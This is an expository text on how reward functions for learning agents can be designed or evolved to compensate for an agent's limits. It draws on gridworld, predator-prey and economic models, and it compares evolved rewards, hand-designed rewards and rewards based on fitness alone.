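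If being hungry gives a reward of −0.05 instead of zero, the entry for the wall falls to about −0.004 after one attempt. That is lower than the entry for any untried action can be, so the agent tries something else. As long as it stays hungry, the actions it has tried look worse than the rest, and it works through the options. Researchers call this optimistic initialisation, because the starting estimates are higher than the true values.

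A perfect maximiser would behave the same way under both rewards, because they differ only by scale and a constant per step, and all agents live equally long. The choice of reward therefore affects only how fast a real learner improves. In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) found the same pattern in other small environments, where Q-learning was faster with a penalty for every step than with a reward for reaching the goal.

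Singh and colleagues therefore count a reward as fitness-based if it has one value when the agent is hungry and another when it is not. This is the fairer baseline, and agents with the best reward of this kind did much better than agents with the simplest one. But many reward functions that also depended on thirst outperformed the best fitness-based reward, from early in the agent's life to its end.

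### Why a small thirst penalty helps and a large one hurts

The best reward function gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for hungry and not thirsty, 1.0 for not hungry and thirsty, and 0.5 for not hungry and not thirsty. The agent can't control when it gets the 1.0, because that only happens when thirst returns right after a meal. Thirst therefore lowers a hungry agent's reward by 0.04 per step. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one had a thirst penalty above zero, and the best results came at 0.04.

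The penalty helps because it makes drinking immediately beneficial. Without the penalty, a drink brings no reward until the agent has walked to the food and eaten. A drink reduces the penalty by 0.04 per step for about ten steps, or 0.4 in total, which is enough for the agent to learn to go to the water. It then spends more of its time not thirsty, so it is more often able to eat when it wanders into the food corner.

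A larger penalty makes the agent lose more reward when it leaves the water, even if it teaches the same lesson faster. A rough calculation, ignoring discounting and failed moves, shows when the agent would do better to stay put.

If reward is measured relative to what an agent gets when it is hungry but not thirsty, staying at the water and drinking gives 0 per step. Each thirsty step then subtracts the penalty p, and a meal adds about 0.55. If the food is n steps away and the agent turns back whenever it gets thirsty, it has a 0.9ⁿ chance of reaching the food before then. When it does reach the food, it eats ten meals on average. Over all trips, it walks back thirsty for an average of (1 − 0.9ⁿ)/0.1 steps.

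If the food is 5 steps away, a trip yields 5.9 meals and includes 4.1 thirsty steps. The trip is worth making if 0.55 × 5.9 is more than 4.1p, so the penalty p for each thirsty step must be below about 0.8. If the food is 16 steps away, a trip yields only 1.85 meals and includes 8.1 thirsty steps, so p must be below about 0.13. So with a penalty of 0.3, an agent whose food and water are in distant corners gets the most reward by never leaving the water, which gives it a fitness of zero.

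In the simulations, some reward functions kept agents free of thirst far more of the time than the best one did, but those agents ate too little. The reward for a means, such as avoiding thirst, has to be small compared with the reward for the end it serves, such as eating, and how small depends on the environment.

### What the agents inherited and what they learned

The four inherited numbers make thirst unpleasant, which is useful wherever the water happens to be.

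Each agent learned the location for itself and stored it in its table. Singh and colleagues show one trained agent going back and forth between food and water by a direct route. Its choices in the rooms away from this route are mostly random, because it has rarely been there.

Singh and colleagues found the best reward by trying every combination on a list, which evolution cannot do. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, used genetic programming to search for rewards in the same world. This method varies small computer programs at random and keeps the ones that score well. The evolved rewards depended on hunger and thirst alone and still beat the best one from the list, because they could use any numbers. When Niekum also supplied up to four variables irrelevant to the task, the search slowed only a little. So variation and selection can find rewards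 of this type, at least in a world this small.

### Boxes that are empty for half a lifetime

Thirst is an obvious bodily need. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues asked whether evolution could also favour a reward for an activity that brings no benefit when the agent first does it.

The grid is the same, but it has two boxes in randomly chosen corners. A closed box contains food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step, and the agent must eat in that step because the prey escapes once the box is fully open. An open box closes again with probability 0.1 per step. Fitness is the number of meals. The search covered 54,000 reward functions, which depend on the agent's hunger and the state of the two boxes.

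In one condition, the agents lived for 10,000 steps and closed boxes always had food. In the other, they lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty until step 10,000. While the boxes are empty, no agent can gain fitness, so a fitness-based reward is the same at every step, whatever the agent does.

The best reward for the longer life gave −0.05 per step for hunger, but only −0.01 when a box was half-open, so opening a box by itself reduced the penalty. Agents with this reward spent the first half of life learning to reach and open the boxes, and when the food arrived they immediately ate at nearly their full rate. Agents with the best fitness-based reward only began to learn that opening boxes leads to food at step 10,000, and their rate of eating then rose slowly.

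Rewarding agents for opening boxes helped even when food was there from the start. In that condition, the best reward function gave a hungry agent 0.2 when one box was half-open and the other open, and 0.1 when one was half-open and the other closed. It also gave 0.7 instead of 0.3 for eating if both boxes were open. Agents with this kind of reward ran back and forth between the boxes and ate from both. This is efficient because an open box takes ten steps on average to close, and the walk to the other box is usually shorter. Agents with a fitness-based reward mostly waited beside one box. As with thirst, the reward for opening boxes could be too strong. With some reward functions, agents kept both boxes open even more of the time but ate less.

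The empty half of the agent's life is an extreme version of childhood. Singh and colleagues connect it to a long series of puzzling results in psychology. Harry Harlow reported in 1950 that rhesus monkeys would work on mechanical puzzles for hours without reward. Under some conditions, hungry rats explore an unfamiliar space before they eat, and they will cross an electrified grid to reach one. Evolution may have made curiosity a primary reward because what a young animal learns through play is useful later.

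The experiment shows that this explanation is coherent, but not that animal curiosity evolved this way, because the designers made the boxes empty so that early practice would help. The liking for half-open boxes is also much narrower than curiosity.

### A reward for doing something different

A later experiment by Singh and colleagues comes closer to general curiosity. A simulated bird lives in three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one of them. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of another corridor. The bird can see a worm only when standing on it. The bird builds a model of the world from experience and always follows the plan that is best under that model. But the model's description of the world's current state includes only what the bird senses now, so the bird can't keep track of which corridors it has already checked.

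The reward has one part for eating and another for taking an action that the bird hasn't taken lately in the same situation. The second part equals 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in that situation. Repeating the action at once gives 0, and repeating it after ten steps gives 0.9. The researchers searched for the best weights on the two parts.

Over 10,000 steps, birds rewarded only for eating ate 1.1 worms on average. Birds that moved at random ate 60.5, and birds with the best reward ate 408.7. The fitness-based reward did so badly because the faulty model predicts food where the bird has found it before, so the bird keeps returning to the corridor where it last ate, but the next worm is never there.

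The best weights were 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for doing something different, so repeating an action last taken ten steps ago gave a reward of about 0.89, six times as much as a meal. A bird with these weights ate nearly 400 times as much as one rewarded only for eating, even though its reward function would suggest that it cared mainly about variety and only slightly about food.

Because of such results, Singh and colleagues do not draw a sharp line between rewards for bodily needs and rewards for activities like play. The reward function includes both eating and opening boxes because both predict fitness, though eating predicts it more directly.

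### Planners that look only a few steps ahead

The agents in these experiments are limited in several ways at once. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) varied only one limit, foresight, and measured how much a different reward helped at each level.

They used the same three corridors, but now the bird can always see the worm. It plans a fixed number of steps ahead, d, and its estimate of an action's value is

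Q_d(s, a) = Σ over s′ of T(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γ max over a′ of Q_{d−1}(s′, a′)], with Q₀ = 0

where T(s′ | s, a) is the probability, learned from experience, that action a in state s leads to s′. A bird with d = 3 adds up the rewards it expects over the next three steps and counts everything after that as zero. If the worm is six steps away and eating is the only reward, every action has a value of zero. The bird sees the worm but can't tell that moving towards it is any better than moving away, so it picks at random.

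For each depth from 0 to 9, Sorg and colleagues searched for the best reward weights on eating and on doing something different. They then compared the resulting reward with one based only on eating, in 200 runs of 200,000 steps each.

At depth 0 the choice of reward made no difference, because a bird that doesn't look ahead ignores its rewards and acts at random. It also made no difference from depth 8 upwards, where the reward for eating already produced the best behaviour because no worm is ever more than eight steps away in the bird's planning. At the depths in between, the best reward helped a great deal, because a bird rewarded for variety searches the corridors systematically until a worm comes within its planning range. At some depths this helped at least as much as looking two steps further ahead.

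Sorg and colleagues tried other limits on the agent, and the table shows worms eaten per step for three of them. In the corridors, the reference agent remembers which corridors it has checked. In the dark room, the agent cannot tell two neighbouring cells apart, and in the windy world, its model leaves out the effect of a fan that blows it off course. In both of these worlds, the reference is the best agent that takes the long way round the difficult area.

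| Limit on the agent | Reward for eating alone | Best reward found | Reference agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot see distant worms | Under 0.0001 | 0.0745 | 0.1153 |
| Cannot tell two dark cells apart | 0.0138 | 0.0895 | 0.0903 |
| Has a model that leaves out the wind | 0.0335 | 0.0806 | 0.0826 |

In the dark room and the windy world, the best reward included a penalty for being in places where the agent's predictions kept failing. The agent learned to avoid those places and did almost as well as the reference. In the corridors, the reward closed only about two thirds of the gap, because rewarding variety guides the agent less precisely than a memory of where it has already looked.

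### The gain comes from the agent's limits

Sorg and colleagues conclude that, in general, a reward that differs from the designer's goal helps because the agent is limited. They conjecture that the benefit shrinks to nothing as the limits disappear. For a single agent in a world that does not react to its reward function, this conjecture follows from the proof in the first section.

The results for depth 0 show that an agent can be too limited to benefit, so the gain doesn't always grow as the agent gets worse. It is largest for agents of intermediate ability, which can follow their rewards but can't work out for themselves how to increase their fitness.

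*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) describes an agent that is rewarded for information about an alarm that may go off at some unknown time. The agent can inspect, or it can watch and wait. The reward favours inspection if the agent discounts the future at all, or if its score stops at some finite time. If the agent lives forever and does not discount, it collects two bits of information whatever it does, because waiting eventually reveals the same thing, so the reward gives it no reason to explore.

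Real animals are never in that position. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, point out that all practical learning agents are limited in computation, data or the way they represent the world. The evidence from Hungry-Thirsty gives less support than these limits might suggest to the view that a reward other than fitness is always better in practice.

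### The best reward for one learner can be poor for another

If rewards compensate for a learner's limits, a learner with different limits should need a different reward. Booth and colleagues tested this in a version of Hungry-Thirsty with episodes of 200 steps. They trained Q-learners with different discount factors and learning rates on 5,196 reward functions, and ranked the functions by how much time the agents spent not hungry during training.

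The rankings barely agreed. Booth and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. It was 0.07 between learners with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, so if one learner did better with reward A than with reward B, the other did too only about 54% of the time. Some of the disagreement may be noise, because each score was an average over only ten agents, but the differences held up when Booth and colleagues retested the most extreme cases with 1,000 more agents.

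One of these cases gave a reward of −1 in every state except not hungry and not thirsty, where it gave 0.1. Over training, agents with a discount factor of 0.8 were not hungry for roughly 87,000 to 102,000 steps in total, while agents with a discount factor of 0.99 were not hungry for only 5,000 to 20,000. A likely reason is that a constant reward of −1 adds up to −1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. This total is −5 for a discount factor of 0.8 and −100 for 0.99. If value estimates start near zero, an agent with the higher discount factor has to lower them much further before it stops trying bad actions.

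The table shows the best reward function from 2009 alongside three winners from Booth and colleagues. For PPO and A2C, which are learning algorithms that use neural networks, the comparison covered only 107 reward functions, all written by human experts.

| Learner | Hungry, thirsty | Hungry, not thirsty | Not hungry, thirsty | Not hungry, not thirsty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, one life of 75,000 steps (2009) | −0.05 | −0.01 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
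| Q-learning, discount factor 0.99, 2,000 episodes | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Q-learning, discount factor 0.5, 2,000 episodes | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| PPO and A2C, 5,000 episodes | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

None of the later study's three winning rewards penalises a hungry agent for thirst. The winner for Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.99 is fitness-based in the sense of Singh and colleagues, even though the search included rewards with a thirst penalty of 0.05. For PPO and A2C, the best reward was the simplest fitness-based one, which had done badly in 2009. The learners in the later study had 400,000 steps (2,000 episodes of 200 steps), over five times the original lifespan. This fits the idea that a thirst penalty compensates for a short life, although the two studies also differ in other ways. A limited learner therefore doesn't always gain from a reward other than fitness.

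### Experts who designed rewards by hand

Booth and colleagues also gave the problem to 30 people with training in reinforcement learning. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings, and those who designed the best agents received a bonus. All the available algorithms could learn from the plain reward for not being hungry, but 97% of the participants added something to it.

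The additions often backfired. Booth and colleagues worked out the best behaviour under each submitted reward, and for 53% of the experts that behaviour failed to solve the task in at least some placements of food and water. One participant gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, reasoning that this is better than being hungry and thirsty. That is true, but an agent can collect 0.3 at every step by drinking for ever. Most experts made this type of mistake, judging how good each state was in itself and forgetting that the agent adds up the rewards.

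Of the 22 people who tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easy placements, 15 had overfitted theirs, meaning they had discarded a reward function that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One of them tried a reward function with which the DDQN algorithm scored about 138,000, then submitted one with which it scored about 1,000.

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, tried to help designers avoid such errors. Their tool measures how closely a reward function's totals reproduce a person's ranking of several possible courses of events, again with Kendall's tau. A reward that agrees with the person on eight out of ten pairs, with no ties, scores (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. In a test with 11 practitioners in Hungry-Thirsty, those using the tool chose a reward from which agents learned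 well 41% more often than they did without it. So even for limited learners, a reward that ranks outcomes correctly is a good starting point.

Natural selection would not favor the experts' most common mistake, because whether a reward function spreads depends on the whole life of the animal that carries it. An animal that sat by the water until it starved would leave no descendants. Fitting the reward to one learner is also less of a problem in an animal than in an engineer's toolkit, because the animal inherits both together.

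### When the world or the learner changes

A reward fitted to the past can still fail if conditions change, but Sorg and colleagues found some evidence that rewards can transfer to new environments. The reward they had tuned for the windy world worked just as well for the same learner in the dark room as the reward tuned for that room. The reverse swap reduced performance by only about 3%. Both rewards depend on how novel an action is and how often the agent's predictions fail, and these features mean the same thing in either world.

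Changes in the learner as it gains experience are harder to accommodate because they happen within a single life. Engineers can respond by changing the reward as the agent learns. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, adjust the reward during the agent's lifetime in small steps that improve its results. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) recalculates the reward for the learner's current behaviour. In a worst case from its proofs, the new reward first penalises the worst available action. Once the learner has dropped that action, the next reward penalises the two worst, and so on until only the best remains.

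If the reward stays fixed while the learner becomes more capable, the gain from it can not only vanish but turn into a loss. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) considers agents that maximise a proxy, a reward that carries only limited information about the true goal. It proves that some such proxy improves on the existing level of performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, but that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy of this kind does worse than if it had acted without any information about the goal. Sorg and colleagues avoided this problem because they searched for a new best reward at every planning depth. The bird that got six times as much reward for variety as for a meal ate well because its model was poor. With perfect knowledge and foresight, it would plan for variety and eat mainly when it came across a worm along the way.

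## Simulated populations in which rewards evolve through births and deaths

The researchers in the last section found good reward functions by scoring thousands of candidates and keeping the best. In most of the simulations below, births and deaths replace this scoring. Each agent inherits its parent's reward function with small random changes and learns from it during its life. Agents that get enough food tend to have children, and the rest tend to die young. A reward function therefore spreads only if its carriers leave more descendants than other agents.

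### An inherited evaluation network

Ackley and Littman (1991) built an early and influential simulation of this kind. Their agents live on a grid with walls, plants to eat, carnivores to avoid and trees to hide in. Each agent has two small neural networks. The action network turns what the agent senses into a move, and the evaluation network turns the same information into a single number that measures how good the agent's situation is.

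An agent inherits the starting weights of both networks, but learning changes only the action network. The agent becomes more likely to repeat a move in similar situations if the evaluation rises after it, and less likely if the evaluation falls. For example, if the evaluation goes from 0.4 to 0.7 when the agent steps next to a plant, it learns to step towards plants. This reward has the same form as the change in potential described in the first section, except that evolution sets the potential and the agent has no other reward.

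In Ackley and Littman's simulations, populations with both evolution and learning lasted longest, followed by those with only learning, then those with only evolution. But a good evaluation was fairly easy to evolve in this world. Batali and Grundy (1996) point out in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* that the evaluation network received the agent's health and energy as inputs, and these two quantities determine which agents die and which breed.

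The original study had no statistical tests and didn't report many settings, including the learning rates. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the world and ran 4,000 trials of each type of population. They also tried agents that use a short list of adjustable if-then rules instead of neural networks. The table shows the average number of steps before the last agent died, with trials capped at 2,000 steps.

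| Population | Neural networks | Rule lists |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 | 1,277 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 1,149 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 1,013 |
| Fixed random networks | 905 | – |
| Random movement, no network | 864 | – |

The original ranking holds, but inheritance adds only about 6% to the survival of neural-network populations that already learn, and about 11% for rule lists. Neural networks that evolved but did not learn did worse than random movement. One reason may be that 2,000 steps leave little time for evolution. The comparison can't isolate the benefit of an inherited reward, because these agents also inherit their starting behaviour.

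### How an inherited reward can decay

In runs that lasted millions of steps, Ackley and Littman saw learned behaviour become innate. This is the Baldwin effect, which the psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed in 1896. An agent that happens to be born with a tendency to approach plants doesn't have to spend time learning to do so. It therefore leaves more young than an agent that has to learn, and the tendency spreads. Children don't need to inherit what their parents learned for this to happen.

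Once a behaviour is innate, the inherited reward that helped agents learn it can stop tracking fitness with almost no harm to the agents. Ackley and Littman found agents that were born good at evading carnivores but whose inherited evaluations were badly adapted. They concluded that the well-adapted action network shielded the evaluation network from selection. This makes sense because an agent that flees at first sight is seldom near a carnivore, so its evaluation of being near one makes little difference.

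Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo's trials were too short to test this, but Batali and Grundy ran a relevant experiment. Their worlds have 16 states and four actions, and each state adds −1, 0 or +1 to fitness. One network chooses the agent's actions, and a second network, fixed for life, rewards it for reaching certain states. The agent gets no information about fitness itself. (The program picks parents by their scores here, so selection is less natural than in the other simulations.)

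In some runs, every newborn's behaviour started from random weights, so no behaviour could become innate. If innate behaviour shields rewards from selection, rewards should match fitness better in these runs. They did for agents that choose actions by predicting the reward each will bring. For agents whose network picks an action directly, the match was about the same as in the other runs. So innate behaviour seems to shield rewards from selection, but how strongly depends on how the agent learns.

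### Rewards for food and movement

Kanagawa and Doya (2024) avoided this complication in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* because their agents inherit only a reward function. Every newborn starts with a random neural network and has to learn all its behaviour.

The agents are discs that push themselves around a walled area and eat food by touching it. Their energy budget works as follows:

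- a food item adds 1 unit;
- staying alive costs 0.001 units per step;
- moving costs another 0.00002 units per step for each unit of force, up to about 0.0023 at full force.

An agent at rest therefore needs one item every 1,000 steps, and an agent at full force needs one about every 300. The more energy an agent has, the more likely it is to have a child, and each birth takes 40% of the parent's energy. An agent is more likely to die when its energy is low and as it ages. Kanagawa and Doya chose these energy requirements so that populations would survive. When they doubled the energy needed to stay alive, nine out of ten populations died out within about a million steps.

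The reward at each step is

r = w_food · n + 0.01 · w_act · |a|

where n is the number of items eaten and |a| is the force of the movement. The agent inherits the two weights, w_food and w_act. They start near zero, change slightly at most births and by a lot at a few, and can't go outside the range from −10 to 10.

Kanagawa and Doya ran the simulation five times, each for about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations. Almost all of the last 5,000 agents in each run had a positive food weight, and most of these weights were above 4. The action weight was slightly negative in three runs, as one would expect if a negative weight helps agents save energy. In the other two runs it was clearly positive, so those agents were rewarded for burning energy.

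They suggest that a liking for movement helps newborns, which have not yet learned where reward comes from. An agent that likes to move will come across food by accident and can then learn to look for it. This is plausible because the average agent lived about 6,300 steps and updated its behaviour every 1,024 steps, so it had only about six updates. The same liking wastes energy in an adult that already knows how to find food, but the agent's reward function can't change as it grows up.

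### How the food supply changed the rewards

Kanagawa and Doya then varied the size of the area and the location of the food, but kept the maximum rate at which food grew back the same. They ran each setting five times.

| Setting | Average lifetime in steps | Items eaten per step | Food weight | Action weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6,310 | 0.001 | Positive, mostly above 4 | Clearly positive in two runs, slightly negative in three |
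| Larger area | 5,718 | 0.0008 | Positive | Either sign, slightly lower than baseline |
| Smaller area | 120,668 | 0.0045 | Slightly positive, rarely large | No clear tendency |
| Food clustered in the centre | 74,318 | 0.0039 | Little change | Little change |
| Cluster that moves between corners | 6,794 | 0.00096 | Positive | Mostly negative in all five runs |

The moving cluster is the most informative comparison with the baseline because agents lived about as long and ate about as much in both. When the cluster moves, agents need to learn where the food is now, and they didn't evolve a wasteful liking for movement.

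Where food was easy to find, the weights barely changed. Kanagawa and Doya attribute this to weak selection, since almost any agent can feed itself. But there were also fewer births. With a population of at most 200 and an average life of 120,668 steps, ten million steps allow only about 17,000 births, compared with roughly 230,000 in the baseline. Weights change only at birth, so they had far fewer chances to evolve in the smaller area and might have grown in a longer run.

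Two more experiments added a second type of food, which the agents could tell apart from the first. In one, it was poor food worth 0.2 units. The weight for normal food was always large and positive, but the weight for poor food ranged from negative to positive, even though poor food is better than nothing. Kanagawa and Doya suspect that a dislike of poor food makes agents concentrate on normal food.

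In the other experiment, the second type of food was poison, which reduced the agent's energy by 0.4 or 0.6 units (the paper gives both figures). In most runs, agents evolved a positive weight for eating it, though a smaller one than for normal food. The area could hold 120 normal items and 40 poisonous ones. An agent that ate both in that proportion would lose between 13% and 20% of the energy it got from normal food. A population can survive this loss, but the reward for poison is still a mistake unless it has a hidden benefit, which nobody has identified.

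### Prey and predators that evolve together

*Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2025) extended the simulation to two species that both learn and evolve. Prey eat food items worth 1 unit of energy each and need 20 to 30 units to breed. Predators eat prey, gaining 60% of the victim's energy per catch, typically 6 to 10 units, and need 240 to 260 units to breed.

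Agents of both species now have four inherited weights:

r = w_eat · n + 0.01 · w_act · f + 0.1 · w_prey · s_prey + 0.1 · w_pred · s_pred

Here n is the number of food items or prey eaten in the step, f is the force of movement as a share of the maximum, and s_prey is the closeness of the nearest visible prey, from 0 (none in range) to 1 (contact). The variable s_pred is the same measure for predators. For a prey animal, a negative w_pred makes seeing a predator unpleasant, which Kanagawa and Doya treat as fear, and a positive w_prey makes seeing other prey pleasant.

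In the standard setting, the simulation again ran five times for about ten million steps. These runs produced 473 to 501 generations of prey but only 47 to 59 of predators.

| Reward for | Evolved weight in prey | Evolved weight in predators |
|---|---|---|
| Eating | Clearly positive | Clearly positive |
| Moving | Positive | Positive in some runs, negative in others |
| Seeing prey | Positive in most runs | Positive in most runs, near zero in two |
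| Seeing predators | Mostly negative in three runs, mostly positive in two | Mostly positive |

Mutation could explain the predators' mixed weights for movement. A predator at full force spends about 0.0057 units of energy per step on movement. If its reward matched its energy budget and its weight for eating were 20, its weight for moving would be between about −1 and −2. A typical mutation changes a weight by a few tenths, and some change it by much more, so a few mutations can make the weight positive. Selection may not have had time to reverse this in only about 50 generations.

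More surprisingly, prey in two runs evolved a positive reward for seeing predators. In both runs, they also evolved a strong reward for seeing other prey. Kanagawa and Doya hypothesise that living in groups protected the prey, so they had less need to fear predators individually. The predators' reward for seeing prey stayed near zero in these runs, perhaps because predators don't need to chase prey that are attracted to them.

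A third run allowed a test of the grouping idea, because its prey had split into two family lines after about five million steps. Prey in the first line mostly liked seeing predators and lived in larger groups. Prey in the second line disliked seeing both predators and other prey, were more often alone, and turned away more sharply when a predator came close. The two lines coexisted for millions of steps, which suggests that both strategies were viable. But the second line became more numerous between eight and nine million steps, so liking predators may have been a disadvantage in the long run.

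### Stronger predators, more food and pits

Kanagawa and Doya next gave the predators larger mouths, which made prey easier to catch. Prey evolved stronger fear and a stronger liking for company, as expected if both protect them. The predators' weight for eating fell, and in most runs it became negative. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that greedy predators wipe out their prey and then starve. They saw this happen in one run, which they left out of the comparison.

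But a predator that spares its prey also leaves more for its rivals. Selection among individuals would favour such restraint only if the predator or its relatives got most of the benefit. Another possible explanation is that a predator with a large mouth catches enough prey by accident and no longer needs to enjoy eating.

Kanagawa and Doya also varied how fast the food grew back. The average number of predators rose with the food supply, from about 18 with the least food to 23 in the standard setting and 25 with the most. Even so, fear was less common with the most food, where most prey had a positive weight for seeing predators. More prey disliked company when food was scarcest, probably because neighbours compete for food.

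In a final experiment, fixed pits replaced the predators. Touching a pit cost an agent 10 units of energy, yet in all five runs that Kanagawa and Doya report, agents evolved a positive reward for seeing pits. The reason seems to be that food collected around the pits, where fewer agents had eaten it, so the sight of a pit predicted food as well as danger. Some agents fell in three or four times and survived. Kanagawa and Doya conclude that fear evolves in response to predators because they hunt, kill and multiply. The pits differ from predators in all three respects, so the experiment can't show which one matters.

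### Why one weight can have the wrong sign

Selection acts on an agent's behaviour, which depends on all its weights and on how it learns. Two sets of weights that produce the same behaviour give the same fitness, so mutation can move a population from one set to the other without affecting survival.

For example, suppose a prey animal is in a group, with its nearest neighbour at a closeness of 0.8, and a predator approaches to a closeness of 0.5. If the animal's weights are 30 for seeing prey and 10 for seeing predators, staying gives it a reward of 0.1 × (30 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.5) = 2.9 per step. If the weight for predators is −10 instead, staying gives 0.1 × (24 − 5) = 1.9. Leaving the group and losing sight of both gives 0. The animal stays in either case, so selection favours neither weight here. Selection can act on the difference when a lone animal meets a predator, because an animal with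 the positive weight will approach. How far the weight can drift therefore depends on how often prey are alone.

The size of a weight can also be misleading. In the standard setting, there are about 350 prey and one new food item every two steps, so each prey animal gets an item about every 700 steps. If its weights for eating and moving are equal, moving at full force for 700 steps gives it seven times as much reward as eating one item. We therefore can't tell from the weights alone how such an animal will spend its time.

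A reward can also compensate for a flaw in the learner. Batali and Grundy describe an agent whose reward network gave nearly the highest possible reward for state 14, although that state adds nothing to fitness. The high reward was useful because the agent's learning rule treats every result as either a success or a failure. From state 12, the agent can reach only neutral states or a harmful one. If neutral states counted as failures, all four actions would look equally bad. Because state 14 counts as a success, the agent learns to go there and avoids the harmful state.

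Another of their agents predicts which state each action will lead to and picks the action whose predicted state has the highest reward. Its predictions are nearly always wrong. In state 1, for example, one action leads to state 4, which is good for fitness, but the agent predicts state 8. Its reward network gives a relatively high reward for state 8 and almost none for state 4, so the two errors cancel and the agent picks the right action. This agent never predicts a state numbered below 8, so its rewards for those states don't affect its behaviour and can drift.

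Testing whether a reward function tracks fitness requires comparing the whole function with fitness. Batali and Grundy did this by calculating the correlation between each state's reward and its fitness. In agents whose networks choose actions directly, the correlation levelled off at about 0.25, 0.4 and 0.7 in three worlds. Selection made these rewards track fitness only partly, and they tracked it best in the world where a state's fitness was easiest to predict from similar states.

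### How strong the evidence is

The most reliable result is a positive reward for food, which evolved in the 2024 baseline, in the larger area, with the moving cluster, with both types of second food, and again in the standard setting of the 2025 study.

The signs of the other weights are less certain, because each setting has only five runs. If chance alone decided the sign of a weight, all five runs would agree about one time in 16. Chance would often produce a split of two against three, as with movement in 2024 and fear in 2025. The family lines in the 2025 study are better evidence that the prey's social rewards affect survival, because they connect the weights to behaviour.

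In the 2025 study's setting with the most food, Kanagawa and Doya had to run 13 simulations to get five in which both species survived. The rewards they report for that setting come only from those five runs, and the rewards that evolved in the other eight may have contributed to the extinctions.

The same two researchers wrote both studies, and the second builds on the first one's simulation, so it is not an independent replication. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2024) also studies changing rewards in a simulated ecosystem, but with a different method.

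Kanagawa and Doya's agents could not have evolved a reward for having children, because their reward formulas contain no term for births. The simulations therefore can't show whether selection would favor fitness itself over food as a reward. However, they could show whether the odd weights affect reproduction, if a researcher took an evolved prey animal with a positive reward weight for predators, reversed the sign of that weight, and counted the animal's young.

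## Pleasure in sugar, sex and beating expectations

Humans, unlike Kanagawa and Doya's simulated agents, can find having children rewarding in itself. People know how children are conceived, and many want them, but they also want food, sex and status for their own sake, even when no descendants will result. Several economists have tried to explain why.

### Why wanting children is not enough

Part of the answer is that a parent has too few children to learn much from them. In an example from Robson and Robalino's *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (2025), option A yields two children with probability 2/3 and one otherwise, while option B yields two with probability 1/3 and one otherwise. An agent that cares only about children tries each option once, then commits to the one that yielded more, tossing a coin if they tie. It commits to B a third of the time, so its committed choice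 yields 1.56 children on average, compared with 1.67 for an agent born preferring A.

People can also reason about the consequences of their actions without waiting for births. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) showed in *Information, evolution and utility* that a desire for offspring is still not enough if this reasoning is imperfect.

Their agent makes a single decision, such as whether to eat a piece of meat that a rival is guarding. If it eats, it survives to breed with probability p. If it doesn't, it survives to breed with probability q. The agent gets a hint about each probability and turns both hints into estimates using the same rule. It has a utility of 1 for surviving to breed and an extra utility y for the act of eating, so it eats if

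y + δ > 0, where δ = (its estimate of p) − (its estimate of q).

An agent with y = 0 eats only as a means to breeding. Selection favours the y that leads to the most breeding, and this y satisfies

E[p − q | δ = −y] = 0.

This means that when the agent is exactly undecided, eating and not eating must in fact be equally good on average. If the agent interprets its hints correctly, this already holds at y = 0, and any pleasure in eating would distort its choices. If it misjudges the close cases, a different value of y does better.

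In one example, the agent observes p correctly, and p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The true q is always 1/3, but the agent's hint about q is a random number between 0 and 1. When the agent thinks the two options are equal, p averages 1/2, which is higher than the true q, so eating is the better choice on average. An agent that wants only to breed succeeds 50% of the time. One that also enjoys eating, with y at its best value of 1/3, succeeds 52.5% of the time, and one that knew the true q would succeed 55.6% of the time.

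Samuelson and Swinkels argue that evolution can adjust tastes much more easily than it can improve reasoning. A mutation can make an animal like carrots slightly more, and selection will preserve the change if it helps, however complicated the reason. Mutation and selection would have to search through vastly more possibilities to build in knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on the body.

The pleasure attached to an act corrects the agent's error about the act's value, rather than measuring that value. Only errors in close decisions matter, because a little added pleasure doesn't change the agent's choice when it already has a clear preference. Courtship doesn't need to be pleasurable in itself if the agent likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it.

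The push also tends to be larger when the agent's beliefs contain little information. If the true advantage of an act averages 0.1 + bδ, the best y is 0.1/b. So y is 0.2 when b is 0.5, and rises to 1 when b is 0.1. A push of 1 is enough to override almost any belief, because two estimated probabilities can't differ by more than 1. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest blinking as a real example. People can hold their eyes open on purpose, but the discomfort forces them to blink within seconds, and they are unlikely ever to have good evidence that they shouldn't.

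### Temptation

The same agent may judge some situations better than others. Samuelson and Swinkels compare a steak ready to eat with one the agent would have to hunt. A hunter can learn a good deal about where the animals are this year and how dangerous they are. The likelihood of a famine is much harder to learn from experience, since many years of plenty can precede one. The agent should therefore trust its own judgement more about hunting than about eating. But the pleasure of eating steak helps motivate both, so changing it changes both decisions.

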